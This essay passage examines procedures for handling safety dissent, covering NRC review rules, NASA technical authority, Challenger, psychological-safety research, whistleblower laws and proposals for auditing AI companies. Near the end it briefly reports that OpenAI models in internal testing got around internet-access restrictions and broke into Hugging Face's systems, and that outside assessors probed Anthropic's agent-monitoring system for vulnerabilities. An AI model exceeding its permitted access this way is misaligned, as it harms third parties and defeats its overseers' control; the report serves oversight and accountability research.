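The 2023 directive set a more flexible procedure than NRC (2015), which it replaced. It added the stage of informal settlement and a pool of specialists, known as the Tiger Team, to advise on new cases. It also let deputies make the decision and senior advisers chair panels. The target for a decision went from 120 days to 135 business days. The directive dropped the requirement for at least three panel members, along with a line saying that people should see the panel as credible and independent. But it added the test for conflicts of interest and required the executive director to approve any departure from the rules on choosing panel members.

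In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to keep the effect of differing opinions on decisions and schedules in proportion to their importance for safety. The NRC replied in July 2025, in *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs*, that it had a new process with targets of 20 days for a non-concurrence and 30 days for a differing professional opinion (DPO). Staff would first have to talk to managers informally, and a screening tool would then grade each issue by significance. The agency would move high-significance issues to other processes, review medium-significance ones, and record and close low-significance ones without further action. It also abolished appeals, on the grounds that they had almost never changed a result. It began applying these changes through interim policies and said that revised directives would follow.

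The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, supported matching the response to an issue's importance for safety. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency put its revised programme into effect in March 2026, with even shorter targets of 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence and 11 to 21 for a DPO. Mike King, the executive director, told the magazine that staff used the procedures about ten times a year or less, and that the agency had been slow to resolve cases, many of which mattered little for safety. The staff who handle a case now work on nothing else until it is finished. In two trials with non-concurrences, they took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past.

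Speed helps dissenters as well as managers, since an answer that takes six months may come too late to matter. If staff had been fitting these reviews around their normal jobs, much of the old delay was probably waiting time. But the new maximum for the whole case may be too short for a hard technical question, since the 2023 timetable gave a panel more than three times as long, 75 business days, for its report alone.

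Grading is also risky when people disagree about whether a problem is trivial, as Ray and Thiokol did over the shuttle's joint. If the grade had followed Thiokol's view, Ray's objection would have been closed as unimportant, and without a right of appeal he could not have pursued it. It would be safer if someone outside the office whose work is in dispute graded the objection and the objector could contest the grade.

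The agency has also narrowed the work of its standing outside reviewers. Congress set up the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts, to advise the commissioners on reactor hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that, under a rule announced in November 2026, the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that this directs the committee's expertise where it matters most. The rule also means that somebody has to decide in advance which issues are novel or significant enough for the committee to see.

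### Laws that require an answer

The NRC's procedures are internal, and the agency can rewrite them. Some other bodies have a legal right to an answer.

In Britain, standard Condition 13 of every nuclear site licence requires the operator to set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of them independent of the operator's operations. The committee cannot meet without an independent member present. The operator must send the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If the operator intends to reject any of the committee's advice, even in part, it must tell the regulator as soon as practicable and give its reasons. Because this duty begins when the operator intends to reject the advice, the regulator has a chance to step in before the operator acts.

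In the United States, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Secretary of Energy on the sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons. It cannot give the Secretary orders, but by law the Secretary has 45 days from the publication of a recommendation to accept or reject it in writing, in whole or in part, and the board can allow up to 45 more. If the Secretary rejects it, the board has to reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish it with the reasoning, and report it to committees of Congress. This second round lets the board point out bad reasons for a rejection before the decision is final.

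The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents and can send recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation. The Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt all, part or none of each recommendation and giving reasons for any refusal. This covers recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the department. The same law does not require airlines or aircraft manufacturers to reply.

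None of these laws requires anyone to take the advice. They differ mainly in who sees a refusal, and when. A British operator has to explain a refusal to a regulator that can stop the work. The Secretary of Energy has to explain a final refusal to Congress and the public, who can apply pressure, but usually later. An NRC employee who filed a non-concurrence got reasons from inside the agency, which the public might never see.

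### Technical authority at NASA

After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, NASA went beyond requiring that objections be answered. The board that investigated the accident recommended that an independent engineering authority control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers of them. NASA responded by setting up what it calls technical authority, an engineering line of command separate from the project's, with parallel lines for safety and crew health. The project manager controls the budget and schedule but needs the technical authority's approval to depart from a technical requirement. The money for these posts comes from outside the project.

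When a decision would put people's lives at risk, NASA requires the technical authority to find the risk acceptable, the people who will take it or their representatives to consent, and the project's manager to accept it formally. Under these rules, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint unless an engineer who did not work for him agreed, and someone would have had to ask the astronauts.

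NASA also has a procedure for formal dissent. Members of a team can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a higher-level review. If someone asks for a review and there is time, the two sides write a joint paper with the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an emergency they can make their case orally and do the paperwork afterwards. Managers have to document their decision, give it to the dissenter and keep it in the project's records. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal all the way to NASA's Administrator.

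The joint paper makes it harder for either side to misrepresent the other, and notifying two levels at once makes it harder for one manager to suppress a dispute. If this rule had covered Thiokol's engineers in 1986, their objection would have gone from Marshall's Level III managers to Aldrich, with a notice to Moore. The rule for emergencies matters too, because the engineers had only one evening to make their case.

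### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer can be independent in pay, reporting line and career prospects, and a company can easily provide some of these without the others. Pay is the most obvious, since a launch bonus rewards approval. A project manager who can reassign a reviewer or rewrite their report can usually get the conclusion they want. Career pressure is harder to see on an organisation chart. A reviewer on loan from a project for six months may not want to return to it as the person who delayed it.

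A reviewer also needs the competence to understand the design, enough time, and access to the data and the people. Without these, freedom from pressure does little good. Suppose a reviewer inside the project would find 60% of serious faults but report only half of those, so the company learns of 30%. An outsider who reports everything but finds only 30%, because the project shares few documents, does no better. With better access, the outsider might find and report 50%.

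The NRC's rules for DPO panels covered the reporting line, conflicts of interest, competence, time, and access to records and witnesses. They had no separate rule on pay, though salaried civil servants have less to gain from a particular result than staff with shares in the company. On careers, the agency banned reprisals and told managers not to mark anyone down for taking part. That ban can stop a bad appraisal but can do little about a promotion that quietly goes to someone else. NASA's technical authorities have stronger protection on pay and reporting because their money and orders come from outside the project, but many of them will still spend their careers among the engineers and managers they review.

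### What a rejection should record

A manager who turns down an objection can satisfy most rules with a sentence such as "we considered this concern and found the risk acceptable". That tells a later reader almost nothing. The NRC's test, that an independent reader should be able to understand the basis for the decision, is a better standard. For Challenger, a recorded rejection that met it would have contained:

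- the engineers' recommendation in their own words, which was to wait until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer
- their evidence, including the bench tests and the blackened grease, and its weaknesses, such as the lack of any test that marked 53°F as a threshold
- the managers' reasons for refusing, among them the leak at 75°F and the two tests at 30°F that suggested a ring would seal
- the engineers' estimate of the risk beside the managers' own, even if both were rough
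- any assumption the decision depended on, such as that the backup ring would seal if the primary did not
- the names of the people who took part and of those who still disagreed
- the name and signature of the person who decided, with the date
- what would reopen the question, for instance a lower temperature at the pad than the forecast, or a comparison with the flights that had no ring damage

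That night Kilminster signed Thiokol's recommendation to launch and faxed it to Marshall. It gave technical reasons, including that the backup ring would seal if the primary did not, but it did not mention that the company's engineers had opposed the launch. With the fuller record, a reader at Level II could have compared the claim about the backup ring with Marshall's own doubts about it in 1982, and would have known whom to call.

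The last item on the list, the condition for reconsidering a rejection, is easy to leave out. Without it, a rejection tends to become permanent, because anyone who raises the matter again seems to be reopening a settled argument. If the manager has already accepted a condition, the next engineer who sees a colder forecast can point to it. The condition should be more specific than the NRC's phrase "significant new information", which leaves room for a long dispute over whether information is significant.

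### How a signature changes a manager's choice

A record can also change the decision. Suppose a manager believes there is a 10% chance of a serious fault. Going ahead gains them 1 unit of money or standing if all is well, but loses them 5 if the fault causes an accident. Going ahead is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 on average, and holding is worth 0, so the manager proceeds.

Now suppose the manager first has to sign a rejection of an engineer's written objection. After an accident, investigators would find the signed rejection, and the manager could no longer claim not to have known. If that raises the loss to 12, going ahead is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3, so the manager does not go ahead, even though the design is as risky as before. The signature requirement lowers the limit on the risk this manager will accept from one in six to one in thirteen.

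The result depends on somebody finding the record. If there is only some chance that investigators will connect the accident to the signature, the manager's expected loss from an accident lies between 5 and 12. At a 10% risk, the manager will hold only if that loss exceeds 9, which requires a chance of discovery above 57%. A form kept in a project's own files may not be that likely to be found. Copies held by a regulator or by people two levels up have a better chance, as do records that outsiders know to ask for. In September 2026 a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) requested non-concurrences from the NRC's chairman, as part of an inquiry into the agency's rewriting of its regulations. The agency could not have supplied them if its staff had raised their doubts only in conversation.

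Requiring the signature will also hold up projects with no serious fault, which in this example make up nine out of ten of those held. That is worthwhile if an accident kills people and a delay loses a few days' work, but not if the worst outcome is a late product. A company can reduce these unnecessary delays by judging managers on the reasons they gave for rejecting an objection. If a careful rejection left the loss at 5 and only a careless one raised it to 12, it would be worth up to 0.4 units of the manager's effort to investigate the objection and answer it properly.

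A manager who sincerely thinks the risk is tiny will sign anyway. At a 1% chance of a fault, going ahead is still worth +0.87 with the higher penalty, and NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. With a manager that confident, the record is useful because it shows the engineer's estimate next to the manager's, provided it reaches someone who can ask why the two differ by a factor of a thousand.

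## Third view: no procedure works where people are afraid to speak

The NRC's staff seldom used their procedures for dissent. The low number of cases could mean that they rarely disagreed with their managers about anything important, or that many of them did disagree and decided not to fill in the form.

People who hold the third view, many of them organisational sociologists and psychologists, accept written procedures but think employees decide whether to use one by watching what happens to colleagues. If the engineer who filed an objection last year now gets only dull assignments, nobody will trust a rule against reprisals. Staff will then avoid the procedure, or use it for show by recording minor disagreements that annoy no one. On this view, people raise serious doubts through a formal channel only if they have already learned in ordinary meetings that speaking up is safe and does some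 good.

### Silence as a shared belief

In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used the term organisational silence for a situation in which most employees keep their concerns about problems at work to themselves. They traced it largely to managers' fear of criticism and managers' beliefs about staff. Managers who think that employees mainly look after themselves, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy tend to keep decisions at the top and ask for little feedback. Employees talk to each other and come to believe that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. Employees' fear gets most of the attention, including in accounts from staff at OpenAI, but employees will also stop speaking up if a company protects dissenters and then ignores what they say.

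In the economist's example, the engineer knew the penalty for a false alarm, but real employees have to guess it from stories. Suppose ten people raise doubts and one suffers for it. If colleagues hear only about that one, because managers handled the other nine cases quietly, they will think the risk is much higher than one in ten. Those who stay silent never learn that they overestimated it, so a manager who has become more tolerant may still hear nothing for years.

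The sociologist Ron Westrum classifies organisations by how they handle information. In *Getting information flow* (2016), he described pathological organisations, which revolve around the power of the person in charge, bureaucratic ones, which revolve around rules and departmental turf, and generative ones, which concentrate on the mission. According to his comparison, reproduced in Open Practice Library's *Westrums Cultural Typology Assessment*, pathological organisations "shoot" messengers, bureaucratic ones neglect them and generative ones train them. When something fails, a pathological organisation looks for a scapegoat and a generative one looks for the cause. Neglect can stop bad news as effectively as punishment, and Marshall seems to have neglected Leon Ray's memos about the shuttle's joint.

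One of Westrum's cases concerns Jack Broughton, who commanded a US Air Force squadron of F-106 fighters. The aircraft's ejection seat had killed 13 pilots. Broughton refused to fly the planes unless a three-star general took personal responsibility for the next death. The general gave in, and the air force changed the seat. Supporters of the second view could reply that a rule should have required a general to take that responsibility from the start. But in this case the demand came from an officer who was willing to lose his job.

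Formal requirements can also lead people to lie. Westrum cites a study by professors at the Army War College, who found that the US Army required more training than its units had time to complete. Commanders could neither change the requirements nor admit to missing them, so they chose which training to do and falsely reported that they had completed the rest. A company that demands a signed risk review from every team every week may likewise get a complete set of forms, some of them false.

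### When nobody has a doubt to report

Fear cannot explain every missing warning. In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch, Diane Vaughan explained the decision by the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs because nothing has yet gone wrong. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly traded safety for the schedule. "Deviance" here means a departure from what the designers expected, not necessarily a broken rule. Engineers find unexpected damage and treat it as a possible danger. They study it, find a reason to think it tolerable, and formally accept the risk. After the vehicle flies and returns, the accepted damage becomes the standard for judging the next case, which may be slightly worse.

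Each step can look reasonable, but people tend to infer too much from success. Suppose a part is either sound or has a fault that destroys the vehicle on one flight in 20, and engineers think the two equally likely. Even with the fault, the chance of 20 flights without an accident is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. After 20 good flights, the engineers should still put the chance of a fault at 26%, though most people would probably regard the part as proven by then.

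Protection from reprisals may help a silenced engineer, who has a doubt and keeps it back, but it does nothing for one who has come to see the damage as normal and so has no doubt to report. Both failures appear in Westrum's account of the ozone hole. British scientists in Antarctica measured thinning ozone but withheld their data for three years for fear of looking stupid, because an American satellite seemed to show nothing unusual. The satellite had detected the thinning, but software on the ground had screened out the readings, so the Americans saw nothing to worry about.

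Newcomers can sometimes see what everyone else has stopped noticing. In interviews for *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, hospital staff were often unsure whether to raise a problem that their colleagues treated as normal. One clinician who had come from elsewhere was surprised by how loosely the hospital handled requests for blood. The clinician said that people just accept it after a while. A company could ask new engineers what has surprised them in their first month, before they get used to it.

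A routine can also help people notice problems they had stopped seeing. *Translating concerns into action* evaluated regular briefings at which hospital ward teams raised problems with their managers. After the briefings began, one senior nurse started asking why a patient was still waiting for a heart scan after three days, a delay that had not seemed important before. This gives some support to the second view, because the procedure came first and changed what people noticed.

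### Just culture and high reliability

The psychologist James Reason considered how a company should handle blame. *The case for change*, a paper on aviation workers, lists the five parts of his safety culture: it should be informed, just and flexible, and people should report problems and learn from them. In a just culture, people who report honest mistakes do not suffer for it, but everyone knows that recklessness will still be punished. Reason suggested asking whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual does little good. A manager could apply the same test to someone who raises a false alarm.

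Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew on research into aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, which seemed to have fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest. They called these high-reliability organisations and identified five habits. Staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line work. They also practise recovering from errors, and in a crisis they let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Weick and Sutcliffe retell the story of a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. Officers sent airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony, which let everyone on the ship see how they treated someone who admitted a mistake.

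This research is weak because it began with organisations that already had good records. Others may have had the same habits and suffered accidents anyway. To find out, researchers would have to identify the habits first and then count the accidents.

### Better wards, more reported errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a researcher at Harvard, joined a study of medication errors in hospitals. She expected better teams to make fewer errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that, across eight units, investigators instead detected more errors where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. The highest rate of detected errors was about ten times the lowest.

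The pattern remained when Edmondson allowed for the possibility that the better units had sicker patients. She concluded that the count depended on both how many errors staff made and how willing they were to report them. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey results, then spent a couple of days in each unit and found large differences in how openly nurses discussed mistakes. A nurse in one unit said that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse in another complained, "You get put on trial!" Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while those in the punitive ones tended to wear business suits.

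With only eight units, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to pass the usual statistical test, so the study can't show precisely how strong the link is. It also doesn't prove that patients were safer in the open units. But it shows why a low count of reports may be bad news. Suppose a fearful ward makes 100 errors a year and reports 5% of them, while an open ward makes 60 and reports half. The executive sees 5 reports from the first ward and 30 from the second, and may praise the fearful one. If a new manager persuaded the fearful ward to report half its errors too, its count would rise from 5 to 50, although its patients would be no worse off.

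Reporting rates can be far lower than 5%. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites research at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one staff reported. At that rate, the count would double if staff reported two errors in a thousand instead of one. Some researchers have nevertheless taken fewer reported errors as evidence that a nursing unit is safer. An independent check of a sample of the work, like the one in Boston, is a better guide. Failing that, a company can compare reports of minor problems with the number of serious accidents, which are much harder to hide. A team that has accidents but never reports a near miss probably has near misses it isn't reporting.

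### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied a furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 427 people in 51 teams, asking, for example, whether colleagues would hold a mistake against them and whether it was safe to take a risk. She also asked how often the team sought feedback and looked for better ways to work, which she called learning behaviour. Separately, 135 managers who received the teams' work rated the teams.

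Teams with more psychological safety reported more learning behaviour, with a correlation of 0.80. Some of that correlation may arise because the same people answered both sets of questions, and someone who likes their team may praise everything about it. When the outside managers rated learning behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.60. Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.47 with the managers' ratings of performance, so it accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings. The link with performance largely disappeared once Edmondson took learning behaviour into account. This fits the idea that feeling safe helps because people then ask questions and admit mistakes.

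Psychological safety varied a good deal between teams, so a chief executive who asks about "the culture" of a company may be averaging over large differences. But only about 39% of the variation in people's answers was between teams, and the rest was within them. Some of the variation within teams was probably survey noise, but members of the same team evidently disagreed about how safe their team was. A good team average could hide a junior engineer who has seen a fault but is afraid to speak.

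Edmondson surveyed one company at one time, and acknowledged that the results could not prove causation. Success may make a team feel safe, rather than the other way round. In 2017 Frazier and colleagues pooled results from 136 samples and found support for most of the links they had expected. State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered* notes that many of these links were only moderate in strength. Most of this research concerns learning and performance at work, and is weaker evidence on whether an engineer will contradict a vice-president over a launch.

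### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Experiments on small groups can test cause and effect more directly. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. There were ten facts about each of four candidates. The best candidate had seven points in their favour and three against, and the others each had four in favour and six against. In most groups, each student saw only six facts per candidate, with three in favour and three against for the best candidate, and four in favour and two against for each of the others. To identify the best candidate, the students had to pool facts that only one of them knew.

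The researchers put the groups together according to whom each student preferred before the discussion.

| The group before discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All had the full information | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

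Even a mistaken dissenter seemed to help. Groups with some disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for the other groups. This suggests that an engineer who is wrong about a fault can still lead colleagues to look at the evidence again and find a different fault.

The difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant, though, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that a 1985 experiment found no benefit from disagreement. They also could not randomly assign which students preferred the best candidate, so groups with a correct dissenter may have had better judges. The experiment also required a unanimous decision, so the other two students had to persuade a dissenter or give way, whereas Thiokol's managers could decide without the engineers.

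Many companies try to get the benefits of disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against a plan. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The researchers had written the arguments that participants thought came from other people. In some versions, one of these people argued for much higher compensation than everyone else. Some participants believed that this person meant it, and others that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Although the arguments were identical, participants who thought they were hearing a devil's advocate tended to come up with further support for what they already believed.

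*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the number and quality of solutions people produced when they faced a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter was more effective than all three, including the one who believed the argument. Charlan Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people find it stimulating when someone truly believes something different, and that they can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

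An appointed critic may still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found devil's advocates improve group decisions, though perhaps partly because they give the discussion more structure. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* reports an experiment with 25 groups that compared devil's advocacy with dialectic inquiry, in which a group debates a plan and a counter-plan. Neither method involved a sincere dissenter. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer.

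None of this counts against independent reviewers who look for faults and report what they actually think. But colleagues who expect a review board to object to everything may discount its objections, as they would a devil's advocate's. Before appointing a critic, the person running a meeting should find out whether anyone there already disagrees. An appointed critic is most useful when people have grown so used to a danger that nobody objects to it.

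### Surveys, causes and power

Critics of this view doubt that anyone can measure a culture. *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management* cites a review that found at least fifteen ways of classifying organisational cultures. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, object that researchers mostly add up individual answers to attitude surveys and treat the total as a property of the whole organisation. A single score hides conflicts between groups of staff. Once companies compete on such scores, they also have a reason to do whatever makes them look better.

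Survey evidence can easily be circular. *Organisational culture variation across hospitals* found that hospitals with a cooperative culture had better safety climate scores than hierarchical ones. But both measures came from questionnaires, so the result may mean only that staff who are happy with one aspect of a hospital are happy with others. Surveys also miss people who have left. *Adverse Moral Selection*, a 2026 paper on hospital clinicians, criticises research on moral injury for focusing on who gets hurt and overlooking who remains. If the most troubled staff resign, the average score will rise even though nothing has improved.

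There is less evidence about actual harm. In 1986 a study of intensive care units suggested that fewer patients died where staff cooperated well, but a follow-up did not confirm this. Although a company cannot assign itself a culture at random, it could choose at random which managers get training in how to respond to bad news, and have outsiders count the faults that each team reports and misses.

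The objection about power is harder to answer. Dekker and Nyce argue that training junior staff to speak up does not change who holds authority. A trainee surgeon who has learned to question a senior surgeon still needs that surgeon's letter of recommendation. They make a similar complaint about just culture in hospitals, where managers decide whether a nurse made an honest mistake or behaved recklessly. In research they cite, doctors thought their hospitals' handling of errors was fairer than nurses did, and many staff believed that punishment depended on who had made the mistake. Talk of culture can also shift responsibility to junior staff. One scholar they criticise proposed penalties, up to the loss of their licences, for engineers who fail in their duty to prevent harm.

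Edmondson's hospital study offers a partial reply. The differences between units had a lot to do with how managers behaved, which suggests training managers first. Senior people may also need encouragement to dissent. Youngreen (2010), in *Status Change and the Presentation of Minority Perspectives*, found in a laboratory experiment that high-status group members lost status when they argued for a minority view, while low-status members unexpectedly gained it. A vice-president who sides with a worried engineer may therefore have more standing to lose than the engineer. But the laboratory experiment did not expose participants to the risk of being sacked or refused a reference. The trainee surgeon would be freer to speak if someone other than the senior surgeon wrote the reference.

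## Fourth view: companies need outsiders who can check and act

People who hold the fourth view think every internal remedy is weakened because the people involved usually answer to the same leader. If that leader wants to go ahead, everyone who depends on them for a budget or a career has a reason to give way. A hospital can ask someone other than the senior surgeon to write a trainee's reference, but in a company that other person usually works for the same chief executive. Although NASA's technical authorities don't answer to the project manager, both chains of command end at the same Administrator. At the NRC, the director of an office could reject an objection to that office's own work.

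Supporters of outside oversight therefore want doubts to reach someone the company cannot fire. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that OpenAI's firing of staff that October exposed the danger of relying on companies alone for oversight. The outsider might be a neutral body that collects reports, an official whom staff are legally allowed to contact, or an assessor who inspects the company on site.

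### Reports to a neutral body

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hill on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

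The next year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots and controllers to report such incidents, and promised limited immunity. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which knew aviation and had no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, largely with the FAA's money. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send it roughly 100,000 reports a year.

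Reporters give their names on a strip that NASA detaches, stamps with the date and returns as proof that they reported. At least two analysts with aviation experience read each report, looking first for hazards that need urgent attention. They can telephone the reporter with questions because the report is not yet anonymous. NASA then removes names and other identifying details and adds the report to a public database. When analysts find a hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but they cannot order anyone to act.

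FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish the people who send them, except in cases of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it. But it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if they reported within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years.

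The waiver rewards pilots for reporting mistakes that nobody else saw. It would do less for an engineer who doubts a design, because that engineer has usually broken no rule and has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator. A neutral body that knows the reporter's name and keeps it secret would still be useful, although a report about one test or training run may narrow down who wrote it to a handful of people.

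### Laws that protect people who report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train the most computationally demanding AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and breaches of the law. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. A similar rule would have required Marshall to send Leon Ray monthly updates. The company must also share the reports and its responses with its directors and senior officers at least once a quarter, withholding each report from anyone it accuses.

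The law also forbids developers to stop these employees from going to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, or to punish them for doing so. Employees who sue have to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

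But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who finds a fault, may not be protected. Unless the company has broken the law, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Challenger's seven deaths would have fallen far short of the threshold for deaths. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated eleven days after the law took effect, has a lower threshold. It invites reports of anything that could create a serious health or safety risk, offers anonymous ways to make them and forbids retaliation. But a company can rewrite its own policy,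 and an employee may find it harder to enforce in court than a law.

The European Union takes a broader approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". In the code's examples of such a culture, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and have enough independence and the right incentives to assess it without bias. They say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, they use the internal channels, and managers act on what they report. The company reminds them of its whistleblower policy every year. It does not retaliate, whether by dismissal, a bad appraisal or a hostile workplace, against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably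 believe to be true.

Much of this could have come from the third view, but here a regulator also checks whether the company means it. The regulator will find it as hard as any researcher does to tell whether a culture is healthy or only looks healthy in a survey. The promise not to retaliate is weaker than California's ban because it is only one of the examples, and companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025. Staff at any company can still report breaches of the AI Act to the European Commission through an anonymous channel it opened in November 2025.

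The United States has no comparable federal law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with supporters from both parties, and there is a companion bill in the House of Representatives. It would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, go to court if the department took too long, and win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill went to committee, and neither chamber had voted on it by the end of 2025. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

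All these protections depend on an employee coming forward, and most help only after the company has retaliated. A court may eventually award an engineer two years' pay, but the engineer has to decide whether to risk the job long before that. If the staff have all come to see a danger as normal, nobody will report it.

### The case for auditors

Auditors can check a company without waiting for a complaint. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed that independent experts use confidential information to check leading AI companies' safety and security claims. They argued that publishing more would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Other industries solved the same problem by letting auditors see the confidential details and publish their conclusions.

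The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its products, including the models it uses only internally and how it makes decisions about safety. In the O-ring case, such an audit would have tested the joint and asked who knew about the launch constraint.

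Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, graded by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice in AI, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at either of the top two levels.

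To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and would standardise their terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. A non-profit body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. An audit would expire once the facts it relied on had changed, which can happen within days when a company keeps altering its models.

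Events in 2026 strengthened the case for letting outsiders look inside AI companies. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who tested only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

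An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company, with access to its systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026 one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer staff from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

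Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors work in companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Companies would have to tell the assessors why they refused any request for information, and would publish a plan showing which recommendations they meant to adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, in time, to a government body. This resembles the duty to answer that supporters of the second view want, except that the person asking would not be an employee. Illinois's SB 315 already goes some way towards compulsory checks by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules.

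### Four assessors at OpenAI

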